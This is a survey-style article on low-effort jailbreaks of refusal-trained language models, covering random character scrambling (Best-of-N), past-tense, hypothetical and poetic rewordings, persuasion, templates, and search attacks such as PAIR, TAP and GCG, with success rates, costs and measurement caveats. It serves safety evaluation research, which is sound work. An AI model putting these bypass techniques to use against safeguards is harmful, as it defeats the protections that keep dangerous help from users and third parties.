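# Low-effort jailbreak attacks on refusal-trained language models

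## Refusal training, jailbreaks and how attacks are measured

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse to help with harmful tasks, such as building weapons or writing malware. Researchers call this refusal training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help anyway.

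Jailbreaks vary widely in the effort they take. A low-effort attack only rewords or repeats a request, so anyone who can type into a chat window can carry one out. A search-based attack improves its prompt step by step, using the model's replies, scores for those replies, or gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. This added complexity has often helped little. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) allowed attacks up to 100 replies per harmful request from each of five models. An attack that scrambles the request's characters at random and tries again succeeded on 81.3% of requests on average, a higher rate than six of the seven attacks in which a second language model wrote the prompts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, jailbroke GPT-4o far more often by putting requests into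 the past tense than by using text from a gradient search on another model.

The five models in that comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones resist scrambling better. With 20 replies per request, He and colleagues measured success rates for scrambling of 7% on GPT-5, 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while a tree search reached 50%, 12% and 43%. Persuasive rewording has come closer to tree search on at least one model. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that a single persuasive rewrite succeeded in 7.6% of attempts on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, against 8.8% for a full tree search. The gap was wider on the earlier Fable 5, at 0.4% against 5.0%. Whether a low-effort attack rivals a tree search therefore depends on both the model and the attack.

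### How refusal training works

After its initial training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes the usual order of fine-tuning stages. Meta first gathered adversarial prompts, paired each with a demonstration of a safe reply, and mixed the pairs into its ordinary fine-tuning data. This supervised stage makes the model more likely to give replies like the demonstrations.

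The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies and mark the better one, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the language model more likely to give replies that the reward model scores highly. Meta trained one reward model for safety alone and collected harder adversarial prompts for this stage. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) notes that some developers also add borderline prompts, which are harmless but look like attacks. Without them, a model may decline harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal.

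Further training can make a model easier to jailbreak. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked Tulu 3, an open model derived from the 2024 Llama 3.1, after each stage of its training. Given ten tries, ready-made templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the supervised stage, 67% after training on preferences and 90% after a last round of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning aimed at safety had mixed results on Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model. The success rate fell from 98% to 75% for an attacker model that rewrites its prompts and only from 86% to 83% for templates, but it rose from 36% to 67% for gradient search.

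*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI has since trained GPT-5 by rewarding the content of its replies, rather than teaching it to either comply with or refuse each request. The training penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards help that stays within safety limits. GPT-5 may therefore answer a doubtful request only in part, which makes it harder to classify replies as either refusals or jailbreaks.

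### Why the same request can get a different reply

A prompt does not fix the reply. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the system draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, a reply of $L$ tokens has the probability

$$q(x_{n+1},\dots,x_{n+L}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{L} q(x_{n+i}\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n+i-1}),$$

as Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) write it in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. Refusal training moves probability towards refusals. It need not bring the probability of every harmful reply down to zero, and someone who asks a hundred times draws from that distribution a hundred times. A setting called temperature controls the spread: at 0 the system always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), and higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance.

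Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful requests 20 times to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each response was graded as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received different grades across the 20 runs. The range was 13% to 24% with the temperature fixed at 1.0, and 5% to 12% with greedy decoding. Larsen attributes the variation under greedy decoding to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent grading.

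These shares somewhat overstate the danger, because a shift from refusal to a hedged half-answer counts as a change and the instability is concentrated in requests whose harm is debatable. Of the requests for copyrighted text, 89% were markedly unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. But chance also matters for successful jailbreaks. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) re-sent prompts that had already broken 2024 models, and the prompts worked again only about one time in five.

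Most tests remove the variation that comes from sampling. According to *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025), nearly all jailbreak research studies only greedy decoding, although deployed systems typically sample. The 2026 comparison by He and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, whereas Hughes and colleagues used 1. In the 2026 comparison, therefore, only the scrambling itself could vary the replies, which probably lowered the scrambling attack's score.

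### The attacks, from cheap to costly

In unchanged repetition, the attacker sends the same prompt until one reply gives harmful help. This needs only access to a model that samples its replies. Hughes and colleagues ran it as a baseline, sending each request 500 times. At temperature 0, the extra attempts added almost no successes.

The Best-of-N method uses a short program to alter the request before each try. The program randomly shuffles characters, switches capitals and adds typing errors, while keeping the request legible. It ignores earlier replies when making these changes, and stops when a reply counts as harmful or after N tries. The method doesn't need a second model to write prompts.

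One-shot rewording changes a request's phrasing but keeps its aim. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes PAP, an attack that uses 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as appeals to logic or to authority. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 to 230 examples to rewrite a plain request with a named technique. The target model, meaning the one under attack, sees only the rewritten request. PAP succeeded on more than 92% of requests within ten trials on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all 2023 models. For that result, Zeng and colleagues trained the rewriter on prompts that had already worked, so the attack was less naive than a stranger's first try. On Anthropic's 2026 models, Franco's single rewrites succeeded in 0.4% to 7.6% of attempts.

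Fixed templates wrap any request in prewritten text, often a role-play, a cipher or a programming exercise. Using one only requires copying and pasting, though writing a good one takes skill. In 2023 tests by Chao and colleagues, ten popular templates from a public website had an average success rate of 20% on GPT-3.5, 3% on GPT-4 and 0% on the Claude models of the time. Newer results vary widely. In tests by He and colleagues, at least one of eight code-style templates worked on an average of 90.7% of requests for the 2024 and 2025 models, but on only 33% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

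Iterative rewriting attacks search for a prompt that works. Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which a second language model, the attacker, writes a prompt for the target model. A judge scores the target's reply, and if the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and score and writes a new prompt. PAIR doesn't need access to the target's internals. The standard setting runs 30 of these conversations with at most three rounds each, so an attack uses at most 90 target replies per request.

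*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned this chain into a tree with a method called TAP. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of each surviving prompt. TAP discards those that have drifted off topic, sends the rest to the target and keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round, for up to ten rounds. It has the same access as PAIR. On GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests, using 22.5 replies on average. Without branching it succeeded on 48%, and without discarding off-topic prompts it needed 55.4 replies. Franco ran a smaller tree on the 2026 Anthropic models, with success rates between 5.0% and 8.8%.

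Gradient search asks for the most. In GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the attacker appends a string of tokens, usually gibberish, and tunes it until the model is likely to open its reply with agreement. Formally, the search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}),$$

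where $x^{*}$ is the agreeing opening, $H$ tokens long. Each step uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, tests a batch of them on the model, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. With 500 steps and 512 candidates a step, one request takes about 256,000 evaluations.

Computing the gradients requires the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. An attacker can instead tune the suffix on open models and hope it works on others. In 2023, at least one of several suffixes tuned this way worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but only 2.1% to Claude 2. Transfer has weakened since then. Ehghaghi and colleagues report a 15% success rate on Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model.

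### Counting successes

The judge is the person, rule or model that decides from the text of a reply whether an attack succeeded. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) define the attacker's problem as finding a prompt $P$ such that the judge returns "true" when given the model's reply to $P$ and the harmful goal. The choice of judge affects the results, since the six candidates they compared agreed with human experts on between 56% and 91% of 300 examples.

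The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested requests, or in some studies of attempts, that the judge counts as successful. When an attack may try several times, ASR@N gives the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. With $s_i(N)=1$ if request $i$ falls within N attempts and 0 otherwise, and $n$ requests in all,

$$\text{ASR@}N=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(N).$$

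A made-up example with five requests and four attempts each shows how far the measures can diverge.

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Any success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | refused | refused | harmful | refused | yes |
| B | refused | refused | refused | refused | no |
| C | harmful | refused | harmful | harmful | yes |
| D | refused | refused | refused | harmful | yes |
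| E | refused | refused | refused | refused | no |

Five of the 20 attempts succeeded, so the attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is 25%. ASR@1 is 20%, because the first attempt succeeded only for request C, and ASR@4 is 60%. All three figures are for the same model and attack.

Published figures mix these measures. Franco divides successes by attempts. For the tree search, an attempt is a whole search on one request, but for static templates and encodings, each of six transformations counts as a separate attempt. The static attacks succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, or 0.17%. The share of the 7,826 requests on which at least one transformation worked could be as high as 1.0%. Static attacks hardly work on that model by either measure, but comparing the 0.17% with another study's ASR@6 would exaggerate the difference.

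Much of this literature draws its requests from three benchmarks. Zou and colleagues built AdvBench in 2023, with 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful instructions for it to follow; later studies mostly use the instructions. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 behaviours, of which 200 are plain text requests and the others involve copyrighted text, added context or images. It also showed that earlier results were fragile, because changing only the length of the reply could shift the ASR by up to 30% under the word-matching judges then in use. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics to detect over-refusal. Because 45 of its harmful requests come from AdvBench, HarmBench or a related competition, agreement between benchmarks is weaker confirmation than it looks.

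### What an attack costs

An attack's effort is easiest to measure by counting target calls, each of which is one reply generated by the target model. He et al. count every reply, including refusals and blocked replies. They count attacker-model calls separately because an attack can reduce one count by increasing the other. ReNeLLM, one of the methods they compared, averaged only 3.9 target calls per request on the 2024 and 2025 models, but it rewrites a prompt repeatedly before sending it. On GPT-5, it used 26 attacker-model calls per request and succeeded on 31% of requests within 20 target calls.

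Counting arithmetic operations makes it possible to compare how much computation attacks use. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate that running a model with $N$ parameters over $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations. Each step of a template attack requires one run of the target model and one of the judge. PAIR adds a run of the attacker model, and their version of GCG adds 128 trial runs and a gradient calculation. For 200 requests with ten steps each, templates and PAIR took half an hour to an hour on one GPU, and GCG took three to ten hours.

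Even search attacks can be cheap. Chao and colleagues reported that PAIR cost under $0.03 per jailbreak on Vicuna, a small open model from 2023, and Hughes and colleagues spent $9 to run Best-of-N with 100 attempts on GPT-4o in 2024. Larger campaigns on current models can be expensive. Franco abandoned the PAIR runs against Fable 5.1 because of their cost.

Accounts of these attacks rarely report how much time people spent on them, although hand-written templates depend on that time. Zou and colleagues do report it for requests on which their gradient attack had failed against GPT-3.5. One author spent at most 30 seconds per request rewording the readable part of the prompt, and nearly all of the requests then worked. The result comes from one expert and one 2023 model, and it does not show that rewording alone would have been enough, because the prompts still included the tuned suffix.

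An attacker on a commercial service also risks losing the account. Providers limit how fast customers can send requests, and may warn, restrict or suspend those who repeatedly send harmful ones. This is partly why He and colleagues chose calls to the target model as their main budget. The risk is greatest for attacks that need hundreds or thousands of tries, even if they are technically simple.

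## Experiments that reword the request

A reworded request can succeed on the first try, which spares the attacker repeated attempts and much of the risk of a ban. The most thorough experiment of this kind is the past-tense study by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, which turns a request for instructions into a question about how people did the thing in the past. It tested models from 2023 and 2024, so its success rates are out of date, but later tests found that past-tense questions and several other rewordings still often worked on models from 2025.

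### The past-tense study

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given a short instruction with three examples, rewrote each request as a past-tense question, which they then sent to the target model. They allowed 20 such attempts per request. Both models ran at temperature 1, so the rewording and the reply could both change between attempts. The attack counts as low-effort because the rewriter received no feedback from the target model.

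Each request got 20 attempts, so the success rates are ASR@20. Three judges assessed the replies against the original request rather than the reworded question. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10, with 10 for a complete harmful answer. Llama-3 70B had to find specific harmful details to count a reply as a successful jailbreak. The third judge, a word-matching rule, was unreliable. It counted 34% of direct requests to GPT-4o mini as successful jailbreaks, while the other two counted 1%.

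The table shows success rates according to GPT-4, except in the column for the Llama-3 70B judge.

| Target model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense (Llama-3 70B judge) | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
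| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for past-tense questions. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it rose from 0% to 53%, and on Llama-3 8B from 0% to 27%. The rates were lower for every model when Llama-3 70B was the judge, which suggests that many of the replies GPT-4 counted as successes lacked detail. Llama-3 8B ran with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) telling it to avoid harmful content, so its low rate does not reflect its training alone.

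Some of the rise comes from retrying, since the rewordings had 20 attempts and the study describes no retries for the direct requests. A fairer comparison uses only the first rewording, which succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The change of wording therefore accounts for 56 of the 87 percentage points on that model, and further attempts account for the rest. The gains often levelled off after about ten attempts, though in a separate AdvBench test on GPT-4o, the attack worked on all 50 requests with 100 attempts.

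### What the effect depends on

With GPT-4 as the judge, rewording requests in the future tense had a lower success rate than rewording them in the past tense on all ten models, and reached only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It still reached 61% on GPT-4o, far above the rate for direct requests. Indirectness therefore seems to explain part of the past-tense attack's effect and the tense itself another part, in proportions that vary by model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models treat questions about history as more innocent, or that the models' fine-tuning data contains more harmful requests about the future. Readers can't fully check the future-tense experiment because the paper's appendix prints the past-tense instructions under the future-tense caption.

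The attack's success also depended on the kind of request. For most models, it worked on nearly every request about malware, fraud, economic harm or government decisions. It worked less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because such requests contain words that trigger a refusal on their own. It also worked less well on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem that glorifies a particular event, probably because a past-tense question draws out an account of how others did something, which can supply a method but not a finished poem or article.

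In a third comparison, Andriushchenko and Flammarion took GCG suffixes, which had been tuned on Vicuna by gradient search, and tried them on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4o. According to the Llama-3 70B judge, suffixes and past-tense questions each had a 47% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4o, the suffixes fell to 1% while the past tense reached 65%. The result shows that a model can resist a technically elaborate attack and remain open to a simple one. It doesn't show that rewording beats gradient search in general, because a transferred suffix is a weak form of the attack.

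The past-tense attack also worked on R2D2, which its developers had trained specifically to withstand GCG. It succeeded on 98% of requests, or 56% by the stricter judge. However, even without the attack, R2D2 gave harmful help on 23% of direct requests.

### Reasoning models and input filters

The study also tested o1-mini and o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024. These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI had trained that reasoning on its usage policies. The attack still succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% of requests to o1-preview with GPT-4 as the judge, and on 50% for both with Llama-3 70B as the judge. In the successful cases, the summary of the reasoning typically included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was about the past.

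The o1 models' answers were often vaguer than those of earlier models. A reply might give general information on how to write a certain kind of article instead of the article itself, or leave out the details of a recipe. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concede that some of these replies would not count as jailbreaks under OpenAI's definition. The o1 models may therefore have been safer than the rates of 84% and 78% suggest, even though they refused about as rarely as GPT-4o.

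OpenAI also used input filters that could block a request before the o1 models answered it. On average, the filters blocked 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones, although nobody had designed the rewordings to evade them. A filter that checks only the request has much the same problem as refusal training, since both must recognise a harmful aim in unfamiliar wording.

### Repair by fine-tuning

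To test whether training could make a model refuse harmful requests reworded in the past tense, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 JailbreakBench requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested the fine-tuned model on the other 50 requests. To keep the model from refusing everything, they added ordinary conversations to the training data in four different proportions. They measured over-refusal on the benchmark's 100 harmless requests. The numbers of conversations in the table are approximate and are calculated from the stated proportions.

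| Refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense ASR (GPT-4 judge) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

After training with 5% refusals, the attack never succeeded in this test, but the model declined more than a fifth of harmless requests. With 2% refusals, it declined only 6% of harmless requests, but the attack still worked on about a quarter of harmful ones. Llama-3 8B did worse on both measures, with an ASR of 27% and an over-refusal rate of 19%. More training data might further improve the balance between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests.

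The rate of 0% is less exact than it looks. With 50 test requests, each one is worth two percentage points. If the requests are treated as a random sample, a true success rate as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 5.8\%$$

would still produce no successes in 5% of such tests.

A larger limitation is that the same rewriter, with the same instructions, wrote both the training and test questions, so the model was tested on new requests in a type of wording it had already seen. The experiment therefore shows that refusals learned on some topics carry over to others within one type of wording. It did not test whether they carry over to the future tense, hypothetical questions or verse. If they don't, developers would have to find each new wording, train on examples of it and perhaps accept more over-refusal each time, while an attacker would need to find only one wording they had missed.

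### Rewriting by the target model, and persuasion

Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, used the target model to write jailbreaks against itself. GPT-3.5 first restated a request in neutral terms. The target model then toned down language that might upset readers, while keeping the meaning, and was asked the result as a new question. If a judge found no direct answer, the target model softened its last version again. Each request was allowed up to 25 attempts, with five rounds from each of five starting versions. The judge's verdict was used only to decide when to stop, and the rewriting did not use earlier replies.

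On 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, this worked about as well as PAIR. With 25 attempts per question, the success rates were 81.0% against PAIR's 72.8% on GPT-3.5, 85.4% against 84.6% on GPT-4 and 83.3% against 84.1% on Gemini-Pro, all 2023 models. On GPT-3.5, the rewritten prompts were on average 2.5 words longer than the original questions, compared with 20.1 words for PAIR. Each attempt takes two calls to the target model, one to rewrite the question and one to answer it, so the number of attempts understates the number of calls.

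Takemoto also sent each original question 25 times unchanged, a control that the past-tense study lacked. This alone produced an answer to 34.4% of the questions on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 55.9% on Gemini-Pro. Many of the questions were hardly harmful. For example, nearly all of those about political lobbying got answers without any attack. The effect of rewriting is clearer for questions about illegal activity, which never worked unchanged on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 but succeeded 60% and 70% of the time, respectively, when rewritten.

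Persuasion gives the model a reason to help, while the attacks above mainly soften or redirect the question. The original attack by Zeng and colleagues used a specially trained rewriter and up to ten trials per request. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests about US crimes, includes a simpler version with five persuasion techniques and no repeated refinement. This version was nearly as effective as PAIR on all the Gemini models tested. Single persuasive rewrites rarely worked on the Anthropic models that Franco tested in 2026.

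### Rewording on newer models

*Friend or Foe* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up to the past-tense study. It compares five rewordings: asking what third parties do, using the past tense, using the passive voice, posing a hypothetical, and asking "why" or "what" instead of "how". GPT-4o wrote the rewordings and judged the replies. Each rewording was tried once, at temperature 0. The table gives success rates on three models from 2025, first for 50 AdvBench requests and then for 100 from MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful instructions.

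| Target model | Direct | Third person | Past tense | Passive voice | Hypothetical | Why or what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% / 1% | 22% / 48% | 72% / 45% | 30% / 41% | 72% / 73% | 72% / 73% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% / 1% | 50% / 48% | 54% / 56% | 32% / 42% | 56% / 58% | 70% / 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% / 3% | 50% / 50% | 68% / 56% | 48% / 51% | 82% / 72% | 78% / 80% |

A year after the past-tense study appeared, the same change of tense still worked on roughly half to three quarters of requests, without any retries. The table also suggests that defending against one tense might achieve little. On MaliciousInstruct, the past tense succeeded on 45% of requests to GPT-4.1, while hypotheticals and "why" or "what" questions each succeeded on 73%.

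Two features of the design favoured the attack. GPT-4o first turned every request into a "how to" question, the form that best suits a past-tense rewording. The "why" or "what" version could also add a sentence asking for a typical example, which changed more than the grammar. Ding and colleagues note that this version and the hypothetical, their two most successful, tended to be longer or supply more context.

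Ding and colleagues also tested how models interpreted the questions. In a multiple-choice test on 100 reworded requests, four models classed 94% to 99% as general requests for knowledge, though they classed at least 99% of the originals as harmful. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models misread the user's intent. But some of the reworded questions are ones a student or journalist might ask, and a general answer to those is not obviously a failure of safety training. How serious these results are depends on how much usable detail the replies contained, which a single success rate can't show.

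Rewording can also change the style of a request. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each once to 25 models from nine developers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average success rate was 62%. When they used DeepSeek-R1 to convert 1,200 benchmark requests into verse, the average was about 43%. The 43% figure is the better guide to what an unskilled attacker could do, because the 62% figure comes from only 20 poems, which the researchers wrote and selected themselves.

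Even the 43% may include replies that contained nothing useful, because the three models that judged the replies by majority vote could count willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe. The size of the improvement over plain prose is also unclear, because the abstract reports up to 18 times and the introduction up to three times.

Past-tense rewording has some effect on image generators too. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *PAST2HARM*, tested the JailbreakBench requests on GPT-Image-2, Gemini's Nano Banana Pro and the older Stable Diffusion XL. Plain past-tense rewording succeeded on 33.8% of requests on average. A version that added more historical context after each refusal reached 62.3%, but retrying in this way makes it a search-based attack. The future tense again did worse than the past. However, the paper reports inconsistent success rates for Stable Diffusion XL, with 100% in the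 abstract and 65.9% in the results table.

### Limits of single-attack studies

Attempts to reproduce these results show how much they depend on details of the set-up. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks from their papers and, where available, their code. The first rebuilt version of the past-tense attack fell more than ten percentage points short of the published 88% success rate on GPT-4o, but it reached 83.9% after a round of corrections. For the rewordings by Ding and colleagues, the published rate of 72% on GPT-4.1 fell to 56%, and corrections did not close the gap. Fang and colleagues found that the core method matched the original code, and suspect that the gap comes from differences in message formatting, limits on reply length and the handling of the rewriting step.

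In slides on the same project, Fang and colleagues use the past-tense result to show why published success rates are hard to compare. The past-tense attack's 88% comes from JailbreakBench requests to GPT-4o, while an attack that disguises requests as database queries has a published rate of 82.2%, from AdvBench requests to GPT-4. The six-point difference doesn't show which attack is stronger, because the requests, target models and procedures all differ.

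Fang and colleagues therefore ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and the same judge throughout. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. Rewording had the lowest average success rate of the five types of disguise, at 39.3%, compared with 66.0% for attacks that present the request as code, a query or another formal structure. This ranking is rough because only three of the attacks were rewordings, and each attack kept its original number of attempts instead of being given an equal number.

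The same test shows why one attack is a poor measure of a model's safety. On GPT-5.1, success rates ranged from 0% for six attacks to 94% for one that interleaves two tasks in a single prompt. A study using only one of those six would have found no weakness.

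## Experiments that repeat the request with random changes

The Best-of-N attack sends the same request repeatedly, garbling its spelling at random each time, until the model complies with one version. In the original experiment, it worked on about half or more of the requests for each of eight language models, all from 2024. Researchers have since had similar results on models from 2025, but tests on the newest commercial models have been much shorter.

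### The original experiment

Hughes and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 plain requests from HarmBench. To keep the requests legible, the program shuffled letters only inside the longer words and altered few individual characters. The target model replied at temperature 1, and GPT-4o graded each reply using HarmBench's judging instructions.

GPT-4o, which judged the replies, could make a mistake on any of the ten thousand attempts, so Hughes and colleagues ignored replies of 50 words or fewer, replies that mostly repeated the request, and replies that tried to decode the garbled text. They then read every remaining reply that GPT-4o had flagged as harmful. If a flagged reply turned out to be harmless, they counted the request as a failure, even though the program had already stopped and further attempts might have worked. This lowered some of the success rates, notably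 for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. They also counted a reply as a success if it gave relevant help, even if incomplete, which had the opposite effect on the rates. They describe most of the successful replies as comprehensive.

The table gives the results for six commercial models from 2024, with the cost of the full run.

| Target model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Cost of 10,000 attempts |
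|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $3,428 |

A single attempt with the unchanged request succeeded for one of 159 requests (0.6%) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the Claude and GPT models, more than half of the eventual successes came within the first 100 attempts, while 70% or more of the successes on the Gemini models took over 100. On all six models, the success rate was still rising at 10,000 attempts, roughly as a power law in the number of attempts.

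The rates for fewer than 10,000 attempts are estimates. Hughes and colleagues reshuffled the order of the attempts on each request 100 times and averaged the results, which amounts to

$$\widehat{\text{ASR}}(N)=\frac{1}{159}\sum_{i\in B}\min\left(1,\frac{N}{n_i}\right),$$

where $B$ is the set of requests on which the attack eventually succeeded and $n_i$ is the attempt that succeeded on request $i$. A request that took 1,000 attempts therefore adds a tenth of a success to the rate at 100 attempts, although none of its first 100 attempts worked. The estimates for small $N$ are for this reason somewhat higher than a plain count would be. The rates at 10,000 attempts are not affected.

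Two conditions made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues switched off the optional safety filter that Google offers with the Gemini models, reasoning that anyone misusing the models would do the same. That is reasonable for a customer who buys direct access to the model, but not for someone using an app whose owner has left the filter on. The experiment also didn't test whether a provider would notice the attack. Hughes and colleagues report no account bans, but some of them worked at Anthropic, which also supplied computing credits. An outsider who sends thousands of garbled versions of a request for a chemical weapon can't assume they would also avoid a ban.

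### What the attempts cost

Hughes and colleagues put the cost of 100 attempts on GPT-4o at $9. According to their paper's cost appendix, this covers both the target model's replies and the grading by GPT-4o. The figure appears to be the total for all 159 requests, since $9 for a single request would mean nine cents per attempt, far too much for one short reply and its grade.

The $9 estimate for 100 attempts is probably too low. The appendix lists $8.66 for 100 attempts, $86.60 for 1,000 and $866 for 10,000, in exact proportion to the number of attempts. But the program stops working on a request once it succeeds, so most of the 159 requests are still running during the first 100 attempts and only a few near the end. Early attempts therefore cost more than later ones. The $8.66 looks like one hundredth of the bill for the full run, which would understate the cost of running only 100 attempts.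 It also leaves out the time people spent checking replies.

However, an attacker could save money on grading. The GPT-4o judge accounted for 95% of the cost for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and a cheaper judge would have cut most of that cost. An attacker who wants an answer to only one question also wouldn't have to pay for the other 158. The number of attempts would probably matter more to that attacker than the price, because of rate limits and the risk of a ban.

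### Images and speech

Hughes and colleagues found the method while testing models that accept speech, which had resisted simpler changes to the sound. They then extended it to text and images. For the speech test, people read the requests aloud, and a program varied the speed, pitch, volume and background sound of the recordings. For the image test, a program drew each request as text in a random font, size, colour and position over coloured blocks. Both tests allowed 7,200 attempts.

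| Target model (2024) | Text | Image | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 67% | not tested |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 33% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61% | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 25% | 59% |

The attack worked less well with images than with text on all six models. With speech, it worked better than with text on both Gemini models but less well on GPT-4o, where the test used a separate real-time version. A model's resistance to garbled text therefore doesn't reliably predict how it handles other kinds of input.

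### Why random changes help

Repetition alone could explain some of the successes, which is why Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times unchanged at temperature 1. With random changes, 500 attempts had succeeded on 66% of requests to GPT-4o, 57% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 23% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper gives the results without changes only as ratios, which imply success rates of about 19%, 3% and 7%. (The discussion of this test appears to swap the figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The order here follows the cost table.)

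The random changes also worked when sampling added almost no randomness. When Hughes and colleagues repeated the full text attack at temperature 0, the success rate dropped by only 0.7% on Claude 3 Opus. The largest drop was 27.7%, on Gemini 1.5 Pro. At that temperature nearly all of the variation comes from the prompt, so small differences in spelling must often be enough to make a model help instead of refusing.

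Repeating a request achieves nothing if neither the prompt nor the sampling varies. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent one fixed prompt 100 times at temperature 0, then found that this amounted to a single attempt. They reran the whole experiment at temperature 1. Studies that report a success rate over many attempts can check for this fault by counting the distinct replies.

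Hughes and colleagues also looked for features that the successful prompts shared. They found no significant link between the changes that worked and the content of the request. They then gave the models lists of successful and failed prompts and asked them to describe each group. The descriptions did not distinguish the two groups.

A prompt that succeeded once did not work reliably when repeated. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt 100 more times and recorded how often the model gave harmful help again.

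| Target model (2024) | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45% | 50% |
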